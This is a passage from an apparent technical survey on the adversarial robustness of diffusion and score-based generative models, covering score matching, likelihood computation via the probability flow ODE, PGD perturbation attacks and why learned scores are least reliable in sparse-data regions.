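# Adversarial robustness of score-based and diffusion generative models

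## What a score is, how it is learned, and what can be attacked

Diffusion models, also called score-based generative models, generate images, audio and other data by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density and points towards more probable inputs. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to work correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A diffusion model does not output a label, so failure is harder to define, and the definition depends on what the network computes.

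### Density, log-density and score

A probability density $p(x)$ gives the probability per unit of volume near the point $x$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $x$ is a list of $D = 3{,}072$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The log-density, $\log p(x)$, peaks where the density peaks and is easier to handle, because products of probabilities become sums. The score is its gradient with respect to the input:

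$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

It has as many entries as the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the log-density rises as that one coordinate increases. (Statisticians also use the word for a gradient with respect to a model's parameters, which is a different thing.)

A one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has log-density $-x^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so its score is $-x/\sigma^2$. The score always points toward the mean, and its magnitude grows with distance from the mean and as the Gaussian narrows. Two standard deviations above the mean, the score is $-2$ if $\sigma = 1$ and $-20$ if $\sigma = 0.1$. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) extends the example to many dimensions, where the score is strongest along the directions in which the data vary least. Images have many such directions.

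Using the score also removes the need for the normalizing constant, which makes a density integrate to one and is usually impossible to compute for a flexible model. The constant does not depend on $x$, so it vanishes when one takes the gradient of the log-density.

### Learning the score from noisy data

We have samples of photographs but no formula for their density, so the true score is unknown and we cannot directly train a network $s_\theta(x)$, with weights $\theta$, to minimise its mean squared distance from that score. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* how Hyvärinen's score matching removes the unknown term through integration by parts. The resulting objective includes the sum of the derivatives of each output with respect to its own input coordinate, and the computation this sum requires can grow with the square of $D$.

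A worse problem is that real images seem to lie near a lower-dimensional set inside the space of all possible pixel values. If they lay exactly on it, the log-density would have no gradient in the full space. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, made this problem the starting point of modern score-based models. In their experiment, the training loss converged once they added a little Gaussian noise to the data. The noise spreads the data over the whole space, so a score exists everywhere, and it puts some training points in the empty regions between clusters.

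So fix a noise level $\sigma$, draw a clean data point $x$ and a standard Gaussian vector $\epsilon$, and form $\tilde{x} = x + \sigma\epsilon$. Write $p_\sigma$ for the density of these noisy points, a blurred copy of the data density. If one knew which $x$ a noisy point came from, the score would be simple: $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, which equals $-\epsilon/\sigma$. Denoising score matching uses this quantity as its training target:

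$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon}\left\| s_\theta(x+\sigma\epsilon;\sigma) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right\|^2 .$$

The target for each training pair is the score around one known image, but training on these targets teaches the network the score of the whole noisy distribution. Chen explains this as ordinary regression. The network receives only $\tilde{x}$, which many different clean images could have produced, so the output that minimises squared error is the average of the targets for those images, each weighted by how probable the image is given $\tilde{x}$. Differentiating $\log p_\sigma$ directly gives the same average. The minimiser is therefore the score of $p_\sigma$, the blurred density, and it approximates the score of the data only when $\sigma$ is small.

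We can check this with the Gaussian again. If the data and the added noise each have variance 1, the noisy points have variance 2, so the true score at $\tilde{x} = 2$ is $-2/2 = -1$. Because the data and noise have equal variance, on average half of the observed 2 is noise. The expected $\epsilon$ is therefore 1, and the regression also gives $-1$.

From the score one gets the denoiser. A result known as Tweedie's formula, which Lai and colleagues derive, gives the average clean point behind a noisy one as

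$$D(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}).$$

In the example, that is $2 - 1 = 1$. A third option is to have the network output the noise itself. Substituting $s_\theta = -\epsilon_\theta/\sigma$ into the loss and weighting it by $\sigma^2$ gives, up to a constant factor, $\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon\|^2$, which is plain noise prediction. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) works through this derivation line by line. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used this form in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Their version also shrinks the image as the noise grows, $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one towards zero. The predicted noise is then multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ to get the score.

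The score network, denoiser and noise predictor are thus the same function in different units, but the units matter when measuring errors. An error of 0.01 in the predicted noise corresponds to an error in the score of 0.01 at $\sigma = 1$ and of 1 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

The learned score depends on how much noise is added to the data. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, $-1$ and $+1$. The score of the noisy density is then $(\tanh(\tilde{x}/\sigma^2) - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. At $\tilde{x} = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 2$ it is about $-0.02$, a weak pull towards the overall mean at zero. With $\sigma = 0.2$ it is about $+22$ at the same point, a strong pull towards the nearer data point. Heavy noise leaves only the coarse layout of the data and, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, distorts the distribution that the network is supposed to model. Light noise preserves detail, but noisy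 training points then seldom reach the wide gaps between data points. The standard solution is to train one network at many noise levels, with the level as an extra input, and to minimise a weighted sum of the losses. Each loss is an average over noisy training points, so errors in regions where such points are rare add little to the total. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) lists these low-density regions among the places where score estimates become unreliable.

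### From noise to images, and from an image to its likelihood

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the list of noise levels with a continuous time $t$ that runs from 0 (data) to $T$ (almost pure noise). A stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term, describes the corruption:

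$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw .$$

The drift $f$ moves or shrinks the point, $g$ sets the strength of the noise, and $dw$ is a tiny Gaussian increment. A theorem from 1982 shows that the reverse process follows an equation of the same form, but with drift $f - g^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of the noisy data at time $t$. The score is the only unknown term. To generate an image, one draws Gaussian noise, substitutes the network for the score, and steps from $T$ down to 0, adding a little fresh noise along the way.

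There is also a way back without fresh noise. The probability flow ODE is the ordinary, deterministic equation

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2} g(t)^2\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right] dt ,$$

and a cloud of points that follows it has the same density at every time as a cloud that follows the random equation. Each image now has one path to one noise vector. Along the path the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the point. Where it stretches, the same probability fills more volume and the density falls. The divergence of the flow, the sum of the derivatives of each velocity component with respect to its own coordinate, measures the rate of stretching. Write $v_\theta$ for the bracket with the network in place of the true score. Adding up the divergence along the path gives the log-likelihood:

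$$\log p_0(x(0)) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot v_\theta(x(t),t)\,dt .$$

The first term on the right is the log-density of a known Gaussian. As an example, suppose the data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. Let $f = 0$ and $g = 1$, so that the variance at time $t$ is $1+t$ and the score is $-x/(1+t)$. The flow is $dx/dt = x/(2(1+t))$, and a point that starts at $x_0$ reaches $x_0\sqrt{1+T}$. The divergence integrates to $\tfrac12\log(1+T)$. The final Gaussian has variance $1+T$, so its log-density at the end point is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi) - \tfrac12\log(1+T) - x_0^2/2$. Adding the integral of the divergence cancels the term in $T$ and leaves the log-density of the standard Gaussian at $x_0$.

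Computing the full divergence is slow with thousands of coordinates, so Song and colleagues estimate it. They draw a random vector $z$ with mean zero and unit covariance and compute $z^\top (\nabla v_\theta)\, z$. The average of this quantity over draws equals the divergence, and each draw takes about as much computation as one evaluation of the flow.

People usually report the result in bits per dimension, $-\log p(x)/(D \log 2)$, where lower means more probable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, Song and colleagues reached 2.99, a record at the time for the version of the data they used. Dividing by $D$ makes differences look small. A shift of 0.1 bits per dimension on one of these images is 307 bits in total, which changes the density by a factor of roughly $10^{92}$. Values also depend on how the pixels are scaled, so they are comparable only when the scaling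 is the same.

Papers on these models often call this likelihood exact, but it is exact only for the distribution that the ODE defines when the network replaces the true score. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes that distribution from the one defined by the random reverse equation, and the two can differ when the network is imperfect. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), the ordinary score-matching loss gives no guaranteed bound on the gap between the ODE's distribution and the real one, so a network can do well in training and still give poor likelihoods.

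Sample quality is measured separately, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes real and generated images through Inception, a fixed image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian to each set of internal features, and calculates the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID is better. The best FID that Song and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, 2.20, came from a different model than their best likelihood, and they observed that the type of noising process that produced better samples tended to have worse likelihoods. Because FID compares whole collections of images, a model could have an excellent FID and still behave absurdly on one carefully chosen input.

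All of this applies both to pixel-space models, which denoise the image itself, and to latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed code. In a latent model, an encoder network compresses the image into this code, and a decoder turns the denoised code back into pixels. Altered pixels pass through the encoder before they reach the score network, so an attacker can target either network.

### Perturbations, their size, and PGD

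An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that someone adds to an input $x$ to push a model's output in a chosen direction, subject to a limit on its size. The most common limits use the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel value move by up to $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and a limit on it lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE* (Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) attacks CIFAR-10 test images with a limit of 0.06 per coordinate on a pixel scale from $-1$ to 1, about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If all 3072 coordinates move by the full 0.06, the L2 length is $0.06\sqrt{3072}$,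 or about 3.3.

Random Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.06 has about the same length as an adversarial perturbation that changes every coordinate by 0.06, and diffusion models routinely handle such noise. The important difference is the perturbation's direction. Suppose an output depends linearly on the input and each of the 3,072 coordinates has slope $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the output typically moves by 0.03. If each sign matches its slope, the contributions add up to 1.8, which is 55 times as much. This ratio is the square root of the number of coordinates, $D$, so it grows with dimension.

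An attacker needs gradients to find the right signs, and computing gradients requires access to a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the white-box setting as one where the attacker has both the model's structure and its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the target network, so they build the perturbation on a substitute and hope it also works on the target.

The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an objective $J$ that the attacker wants to raise, the L-infinity version repeats

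$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(x^k)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any coordinate that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. In the L2 version the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens $\delta$ whenever it is too long. *Torchattacks* (2020), a widely available software library, also begins from a random point inside the allowed region.

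Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as a general test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse inputs might still exist. Their evidence came from image classifiers. Diffusion models are harder to differentiate because the path from input to output may include dozens of network evaluations and random draws. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still considers PGD the standard benchmark attack. A successful run proves that a weakness exists, but a run can also fail because the search was poor.

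### Three targets

An attacker can target the likelihood that a model assigns to an input. Arvinte and colleagues formulate the attack as maximising $\log p_\theta^{\mathrm{ODE}}(x+\delta)$ over the allowed $\delta$, but an attacker can also minimise it. Such attacks matter because density estimates can be used to flag inputs unlike the training data, to classify, and to measure uncertainty. A large change in likelihood is not necessarily a model error. Suppose PGD maximises the exact log-density of a standard Gaussian, starting from $x = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and step size $\alpha = 0.2$. The point moves to 1.8, then 1.6, then stops at the limit of 1.5, and the log-density rises by 0.875. The attack succeeds but reveals no error, because the true density really is higher at the new point. A log-likelihood adversary should therefore be defined as a small perturbation that greatly changes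 the model's log-likelihood without a similar change in the true density.

The second target is the denoiser's output. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the noisy input at some noise level and tries to make the result differ as much as possible from what it would have been. By Tweedie's formula the denoised image moves by

$$\delta + \sigma^2\left[s_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta) - s_\theta(\tilde{x})\right],$$

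so the damage depends on how steeply the score network varies from place to place. Some steepness belongs to the right answer. With the two data points at $-1$ and $+1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, a shift of the input from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ carries the output of the perfect denoiser from $-0.99$ to $0.99$. To show that a trained denoiser is at fault, one needs some idea of how the correct one would have moved.

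Finally, an attacker can target a system that contains a diffusion model. The main case is purification, in which a defender adds noise to an incoming image and then denoises it, hoping to remove any attack before a classifier processes the result. The attacker then optimizes the classifier's loss, and needs the denoiser to err only in a way that makes the final label wrong. Success is easy to define because the image has a correct label, and the attack succeeds if the system doesn't return it.

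Some attacks use a diffusion model to generate adversarial images for a classifier. These attacks target the classifier, not the diffusion model, so their results provide little evidence about errors in the score.

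## Why the learned score is least reliable where data are sparse

The likelihood, the denoiser and the purifier all rely on one score network, so knowing where that network is wrong helps an attacker target any of them. Its errors tend to be largest where training data are sparse, for several reasons.

### Errors in empty regions barely affect the loss

Minimising the denoising loss amounts to minimising the mean squared distance between the network and the true score,

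$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\|s_\theta(x)-s(x)\|^2=\int p(x)\,\|s_\theta(x)-s(x)\|^2\,dx .$$

The training loss weights the score error at each point by the density there, so an error where the density is a million times lower counts a million times less. With a finite training set, errors in a region that no training point reaches do not count at all.

Suppose half the data come from a Gaussian with unit variance centred at $-5$ and half from one centred at $+5$. The true score is

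$$s(x) = -x + 5\tanh(5x).$$

Near $+5$ the score is almost exactly $5-x$, which has slope $-1$ and pulls points towards the centre of the cluster. Around the midpoint the pull switches from one cluster to the other, and the score climbs from $-4.4$ at $x=-0.46$ to $+4.4$ at $x=0.46$. The score is steepest at zero, where its slope is 24, but the data give very little information about it there. A sample of 10,000 points contains about 400 within 0.1 of each centre, while the expected number within 0.1 of the midpoint is 0.003. Raising that expected number to one would take a sample of more than three million points.

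An error in the gap between the clusters can badly distort the learned distribution while barely changing the loss. Suppose the network's output is exact except that it is too high by 1 everywhere between $-1$ and $1$. This interval holds about 0.003% of the probability, so the mean squared error is only 0.00003. But the difference in log-density between two points is the integral of the score from one to the other, so an error of 1 over a length of 2 raises the log-density of the whole right-hand cluster by 2 relative to the left one. The model then gives the right-hand cluster 88% of the probability instead of the correct 50%.

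*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* showed that, in a two-dimensional example with clusters centred at $(-5,-5)$ and $(5,5)$, the estimated score was reliable only near the centres. Early samplers used Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little noise. According to *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), such a sampler may fail to converge to the right distribution when its path passes through regions without training data.

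### Data that lie near a thin set

Images have a second kind of empty region, which starts right next to the data. If images lie near a lower-dimensional set, a small step away from that set, in an off-manifold direction, reaches inputs that the training data do not cover.

Take data in the plane that lie exactly on the horizontal axis, with a standard Gaussian as the horizontal coordinate, and add noise with $\sigma = 0.01$. The score of the noisy density is

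$$\left(-\frac{x_1}{1+\sigma^2},\; -\frac{x_2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The true score's slope is about $-1$ along the axis and $-10{,}000$ across it. Nearly all noisy training points lie within 0.03 of the axis, and only about one in 500 million lies as far away as 0.06. At 0.06 above the axis, the true vertical score is $-600$. The network has to extrapolate to estimate the score there, and a 10% error in the slope changes its output by 60.

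The same comparison works for the CIFAR-10 images of the previous section. At $\sigma = 0.01$, a noisy training image lies about $0.01\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.55, from its clean original. The attack in that section can move the image by 3.3, six times as far. Training at this noise level practically never includes an image that far from its original. Training at higher noise levels does, but the network also takes the noise level as input, so what it learns at those levels may not carry over to $\sigma = 0.01$.

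### Counting random paths

Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Estimation of Topological Dimension with Harmonic Score Maps*, give a more statistical account of the problem. They start from the Langevin equation

$$dX = \nabla \log p(X)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW ,$$

which leaves the density $p$ unchanged: if a cloud of points has density $p$ at the start, it keeps that density. Now remove the first term, so that the points wander at random. The cloud spreads out, with more points moving from dense regions to sparse ones than the other way.

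The net flow of points through a very small disk is the number crossing in one direction minus the number crossing in the other. (In a space of $D$ dimensions, the "disk" has $D-1$.) Measuring it with the disk at every angle gives the direction and strength of the flow at that location. Keeping the cloud stationary requires pushing the points back against this flow, and the required push is the score. Random motion produces a flow of $-\nabla p$ and a drift $s$ produces a flow of $p\,s$, so the two cancel when $s = \nabla p / p = \nabla \log p$.

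Learning a score resembles estimating a rate from counts. In a large empty region, few paths cross any given disk, so the estimate has a high variance. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the count. In the two-cluster example, the region around a centre holds roughly 130,000 times as many points as the region around the midpoint, which would make the error at the midpoint about 360 times larger. Data near a thin set cause another difficulty, because a path can leave the set, travel through the empty space around it and return somewhere else. Someone who observes only the set misses the crossings in between, so the path seems to jump.

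Yeats and colleagues offer this heuristic argument as motivation and as a possible framework for later proofs. A neural network does not keep a separate count for each location. Its weights are shared, so data in one place affect its output in another. A smooth network may estimate the score well in a gap between data, or make a consistent error there that has little to do with variance. Counting paths is therefore a good way to identify where an estimate has little data to support it, but it cannot give the size of a particular network's error. More paths pass through a ball than through a disk at its centre, so Yeats and colleagues propose making the score at each point close to its local average.

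### How noise fills the gaps, and why they reopen

Adding noise to the training data was the original remedy for regions without data. In the two-cluster example, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ increases each cluster's variance to $1+\sigma^2$. The next table gives the expected number of points near the midpoint, out of 10,000 noisy points, and the slope the network would have to learn there.

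| Noise level $\sigma$ | Expected points within 0.1 of the midpoint | Slope of the score at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0031 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.0035 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 29 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 97 | $-0.0015$ |

Besides bringing training points into the gap, noise flattens the function. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it has hardly begun to do either.

More passes over the training data do not make up for the missing data in the gap at low noise, because each pass draws fresh noise but reuses the same 10,000 clean points. With unlimited passes, the function that minimises the loss is the empirical score, the exact score of the training points after noise is added. Suppose the training points nearest the midpoint lie at $1.4$ and $-1.6$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the nearer one outweighs the other by a factor of about $e^{30}$, or $10^{13}$, and the empirical score at zero is $1.4/0.01 = 140$, although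 the true score there is zero by symmetry. Another sample from the same distribution could give an equally large negative score. At $\sigma = 5$, the empirical score at the midpoint averages over thousands of points and hardly depends on the sample. Real networks are too smooth to reproduce every such sample-dependent error, but at low noise the data alone do not determine what they should output in the gap.

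Song and Ermon's 2019 sampler avoids this problem by starting at the highest noise level and working down. It crosses the sparse regions while the score there is easy to estimate, and uses the low-noise scores only once it is close to the data. But an attacker can submit an input that lies away from the data and have the network evaluate it at a low noise level immediately.

### Two networks, two sets of faces

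*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (Pavlova and Wei, 2025) tests how much learned scores vary at low noise. Pavlova and Wei used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels in greyscale. They drew pairs of training sets with no image in common, containing 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images each, and trained one denoiser on each set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had earlier found that two denoisers trained on large separate sets turn the same pure noise into similar new faces, which suggests that both have learned the same distribution. Pavlova and Wei reproduced this result, then started the denoisers much closer to real images by adding only a little noise to 200 of them.

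The pair of networks trained on 100,000 images gave closely matching denoising directions at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees, so at least one network must be off the correct direction by 28 degrees or more. Their outputs moved closer together during denoising that started from high noise, but moved apart when it started from low noise.

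More data helped up to a point. With 1,000 images or fewer, the similarity at low noise fell towards zero. With 10,000 or more, the distance between the outputs was about ten times smaller, but the lowest similarity levelled off at 0.55 to 0.60, so the learned score still varied locally after training on 100,000 images.

The networks also stopped being useful as denoisers at low noise levels. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the output of the model trained on 100,000 images was barely closer to the clean image than the noisy input was, and below that level it was further away. This happened on both training and test images, so simple memorisation cannot be the reason. A model trained on 100 images restored its training images almost perfectly but did even worse than the first model on new ones.

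Part of this may come from the choice of loss. The main denoiser in the study minimised the squared error of the reconstructed image. At $\sigma = 0.001$, a network that returned its input unchanged would have a squared error of one millionth per pixel, so training could reduce the loss very little further. Converting a denoiser's output into a score then divides its error by $\sigma^2$, which at this noise level multiplies it by a million. Pavlova and Wei also trained networks directly on the score, and these still diverged, though less sharply.

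The true score for photographs is unknown, so Pavlova and Wei also used two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, whose score can be computed. Each training set had up to 100,000 points. On well-separated round clusters, all the models had low errors even in sparse regions, so low density alone does not guarantee a bad score. On long, narrow clusters, the reconstruction-trained network failed in the low-density tails, while the score-trained networks did much better. On twelve narrow clusters arranged in a spiral, every model cut straight across towards the middle. The errors were worst where the data were sparse and had a shape that the network did not easily fit.

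In a further test in 100 dimensions, two networks trained on separate samples disagreed most for round clusters and less for data near a thin two-dimensional surface. This is a reason not to assume that data near a thin surface always produce the most variable scores. It doesn't show that the networks were more accurate there, because both could share the same error. The study's photographs were all faces, and all its image models worked in pixel space.

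### Sparse cuts and isoperimetry

The two-cluster example is a case of a more general theory. *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (Koehler, Heckett and Risteski, 2022) links the quality of score matching to isoperimetry, the study of how much boundary is needed to enclose a given volume. For a probability distribution, each cut that splits the space in two has a ratio, which is the probability on the smaller side divided by the density summed along the cut. The isoperimetric constant is the largest such ratio over all possible cuts. For a single standard Gaussian cut at its mean, the ratio is $0.5/0.399$, or 1.25. For the two clusters cut at the midpoint, it is $0.5/0.0000015$, about 336,000. Koehler and colleagues call such a cut sparse because a lot of probability lies on both sides and almost none on the boundary.

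Their positive result bounds the distance between the true distribution $p$ and the learned distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\;\le\; C_{LS}(q)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left\|\nabla\log p(x)-\nabla\log q(x)\right\|^2 .$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which $\log p$ exceeds $\log q$ on real data. The factor $C_{LS}(q)$, the log-Sobolev constant, is closely related to the isoperimetric constant and becomes very large when the distribution has well-separated peaks with deep valleys between them. The inequality therefore guarantees that a low score-matching loss means a good model only if this constant is small. The network described earlier, which gave the right-hand cluster 88% of the probability, had a mean squared error of 0.00003 and a divergence of about 0.43, so the constant must exceed 13,000 for the inequality to hold.

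In the other direction, Koehler and colleagues prove that for a density with two peaks at $\pm a$, score matching can be less efficient than maximum likelihood by a factor that grows at least as fast as $e^{a^2/8}$. Moving the peaks from $\pm5$ to $\pm10$ multiplies this lower bound by almost 12,000. The result requires a model flexible enough to represent a step between the two peaks. When they removed the component that could represent this step from their simulation, score matching performed almost as well as maximum likelihood.

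A neural network flexible enough to represent a distribution can still fail to learn it where data are sparse. In one experiment, a network with 2,048 hidden units was trained for 300,000 steps on fresh samples from a mixture of two Gaussians. When the peaks were close together, it learned the distribution. When they were far apart, it reproduced the shape of each peak almost perfectly but got their relative weights wrong. The test loss was still near its minimum because hardly any test points fell between the peaks, where the error was.

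Score matching can also fail without sparse cuts. In another simulation, the density had a single peak with a rapid ripple, and the score matching estimates worsened as the ripple became faster, while maximum likelihood stayed accurate. A log-density that changes quickly has a large and rapidly varying gradient, which is hard to fit even where data are plentiful. These results all concern score matching on one distribution, and Koehler and colleagues leave open how much using many noise levels helps.

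### Average error and worst error

A low training loss limits the average error over the noisy data but places almost no limit on the error at a particular point. Suppose a score network has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, so that its mean squared error is 0.0001. An error of 10 on a region with probability one in a million contributes $10^2 \times 10^{-6} = 0.0001$, so the network could have an error of 10 in that region and no error anywhere else. In general, a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ permits an error of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{r}$ on a region of probability $r$.

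In high dimensions, a very improbable region can be close to nearly all ordinary inputs. Consider a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the region where one chosen coordinate exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. A typical point has length $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55, and can enter the region by moving about 4.75 along the chosen coordinate, less than a tenth of its length. A random step of length 4.75 typically changes that coordinate by only about 0.09, so it almost never reaches the region.

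### What theorems about sampling guarantee

Diffusion models nevertheless generate good samples, and theorems explain why. Such theorems assume that the score is estimated accurately, as *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes, but they measure accuracy differently. Some earlier proofs required a small error at every point. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022) consider this unrealistic in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, because one can't expect accuracy where there may be no samples. Their theorem requires only a small average error.

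It assumes that the true score at every noise level changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points, that the data have a finite mean squared length $m^2$, and that the network's root-mean-square error under the noisy data density is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If $\hat p$ is the distribution of generated samples, then up to a constant factor

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p_0) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_0,\gamma)}\;e^{-T} + \left(L\sqrt{Dh}+Lmh\right)\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{T} .$$

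TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The first term arises because the sampler starts from a Gaussian $\gamma$, while the data after time $T$ are only approximately Gaussian. The second comes from the finite step size $h$, and the third from the network's errors. The guarantee allows the data to have any number of separate clusters. If the data lie exactly on a thin set, the original score does not exist, so Chen and colleagues stop the sampler slightly early and obtain a weaker guarantee.

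A bound on the average error is enough for the proof, which compares the random paths of the ideal reverse process with those of the sampler. By Girsanov's theorem, which relates random processes with different drifts, the divergence between the two sets of paths is at most the squared drift error, added up over time and averaged over the ideal paths. At each time, the points on the ideal paths have exactly the density $p_t$ of the noisy data, the same density used to average the error in training. The ideal process seldom visits regions that the training data seldom reach, so errors there have little effect on the distribution of samples.

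Suppose the learned score has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ under $p_t$, but an attacker draws inputs from a different density $a$ that is nowhere more than $M$ times $p_t$. The mean squared error on the attacker's inputs is then at most $M\varepsilon^2$. If $M$ is 2, this guarantee is nearly as good as the one under $p_t$. If $M$ is a million and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the root-mean-square error may be as large as 10. An attacker who always submits the same point puts all the probability there, so no finite $M$ exists and the average error under $p_t$ does not bound the error at that point.

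Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis (2024) show in *Score-based generative models are provably robust* that the distribution of generated samples stays near the data distribution despite errors from limited training data, an imperfect network, early stopping and the choice of starting noise. This is a different sense of "robust" from the one in adversarial robustness. They measure distance by how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To keep the mathematics simple, they work on a bounded space whose opposite edges join up.

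Their bound still relies on an average score error, but multiplies it by

$$1+\sqrt{\|\nabla s_\theta\|_\infty},$$

where $\|\nabla s_\theta\|_\infty$ is the greatest steepness of the learned score anywhere. In the example with data on a line, the steepness at $\sigma = 0.01$ is 10,000 and the factor is 101. Reducing the noise further makes the factor larger, and without early stopping the bound for a model trained on a finite sample becomes vacuous. Mimikos-Stamatopoulos and colleagues conclude that pushing the training loss ever lower need not give a better model, because the network then has to fit an increasingly rough function.

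Both proofs depend on the fresh noise the sampler adds at every step. In Mimikos-Stamatopoulos et al., this noise smooths out the effects of local errors. The probability flow ODE adds no noise, so neither theorem covers likelihoods computed with it.

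## Small changes that mislead the model's likelihood

Without such guarantees, most evidence about the robustness of a diffusion model's likelihood comes from attacks. That evidence is easy to misread because even a perfect model's likelihood can change enormously when an image changes slightly.

### When a change in likelihood is an error

Write $p$ for the true density and $p_\theta$ for the model's. A perturbation $\delta$ changes their logarithms by

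$$\Delta = \log p(x+\delta)-\log p(x), \qquad \Delta_\theta = \log p_\theta(x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(x).$$

The model's sensitivity to the perturbation is $|\Delta_\theta|$, and its error is $|\Delta_\theta-\Delta|$. Given a size limit $\varepsilon$ and a threshold $\tau$, a log-likelihood adversary is an input $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ for which the sensitivity and the error both exceed $\tau$.

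Integrating the score along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives the true change:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 s(x+u\delta)\cdot\delta\;du .$$

The same formula with $\nabla\log p_\theta$ in place of $s$ gives $\Delta_\theta$. The error is therefore the integral of the difference between the two gradients, so an attacker needs a path along which they differ and a $\delta$ aligned with that difference. If they differ by 1 in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of 0.06 per coordinate with matching signs produces an error of $0.06 \times 3072$, or about 184 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

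Consider a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01 in one direction. The score in that direction is $-x/0.0001$, and a move of 0.1 from the mean changes the log-density by

$$-\int_0^{0.1}\frac{x}{0.0001}\,dx = -50 .$$

The density falls by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, or 50 nats, and an accurate model's likelihood falls by the same amount. If a model has learned a standard deviation of 0.02, its log-likelihood falls by only 12.5 nats. This model is four times less sensitive than the exact model but understates the drop by 37.5 nats, so a test based only on the size of the drop would rank it above the exact model.

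Nobody knows $\Delta$ for photographs, so researchers often assume that two images that look the same are about equally probable. The Gaussian example shows how this can fail. Faint noise moves a photograph in directions in which photographs hardly vary, so its true density may fall a long way even though the change is invisible. Appearance is a better guide to large differences, such as that between a photograph and television static.

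### The first attacks, on normalizing flows

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked the likelihoods of normalizing flows, which turn an image into a vector of Gaussian noise through invertible layers. The log-likelihood is the Gaussian log-density of that vector plus a term for how much the layers stretch the space around the image, so it has the same two parts as the likelihood from the probability flow ODE. Training maximises this log-likelihood directly and involves no score.

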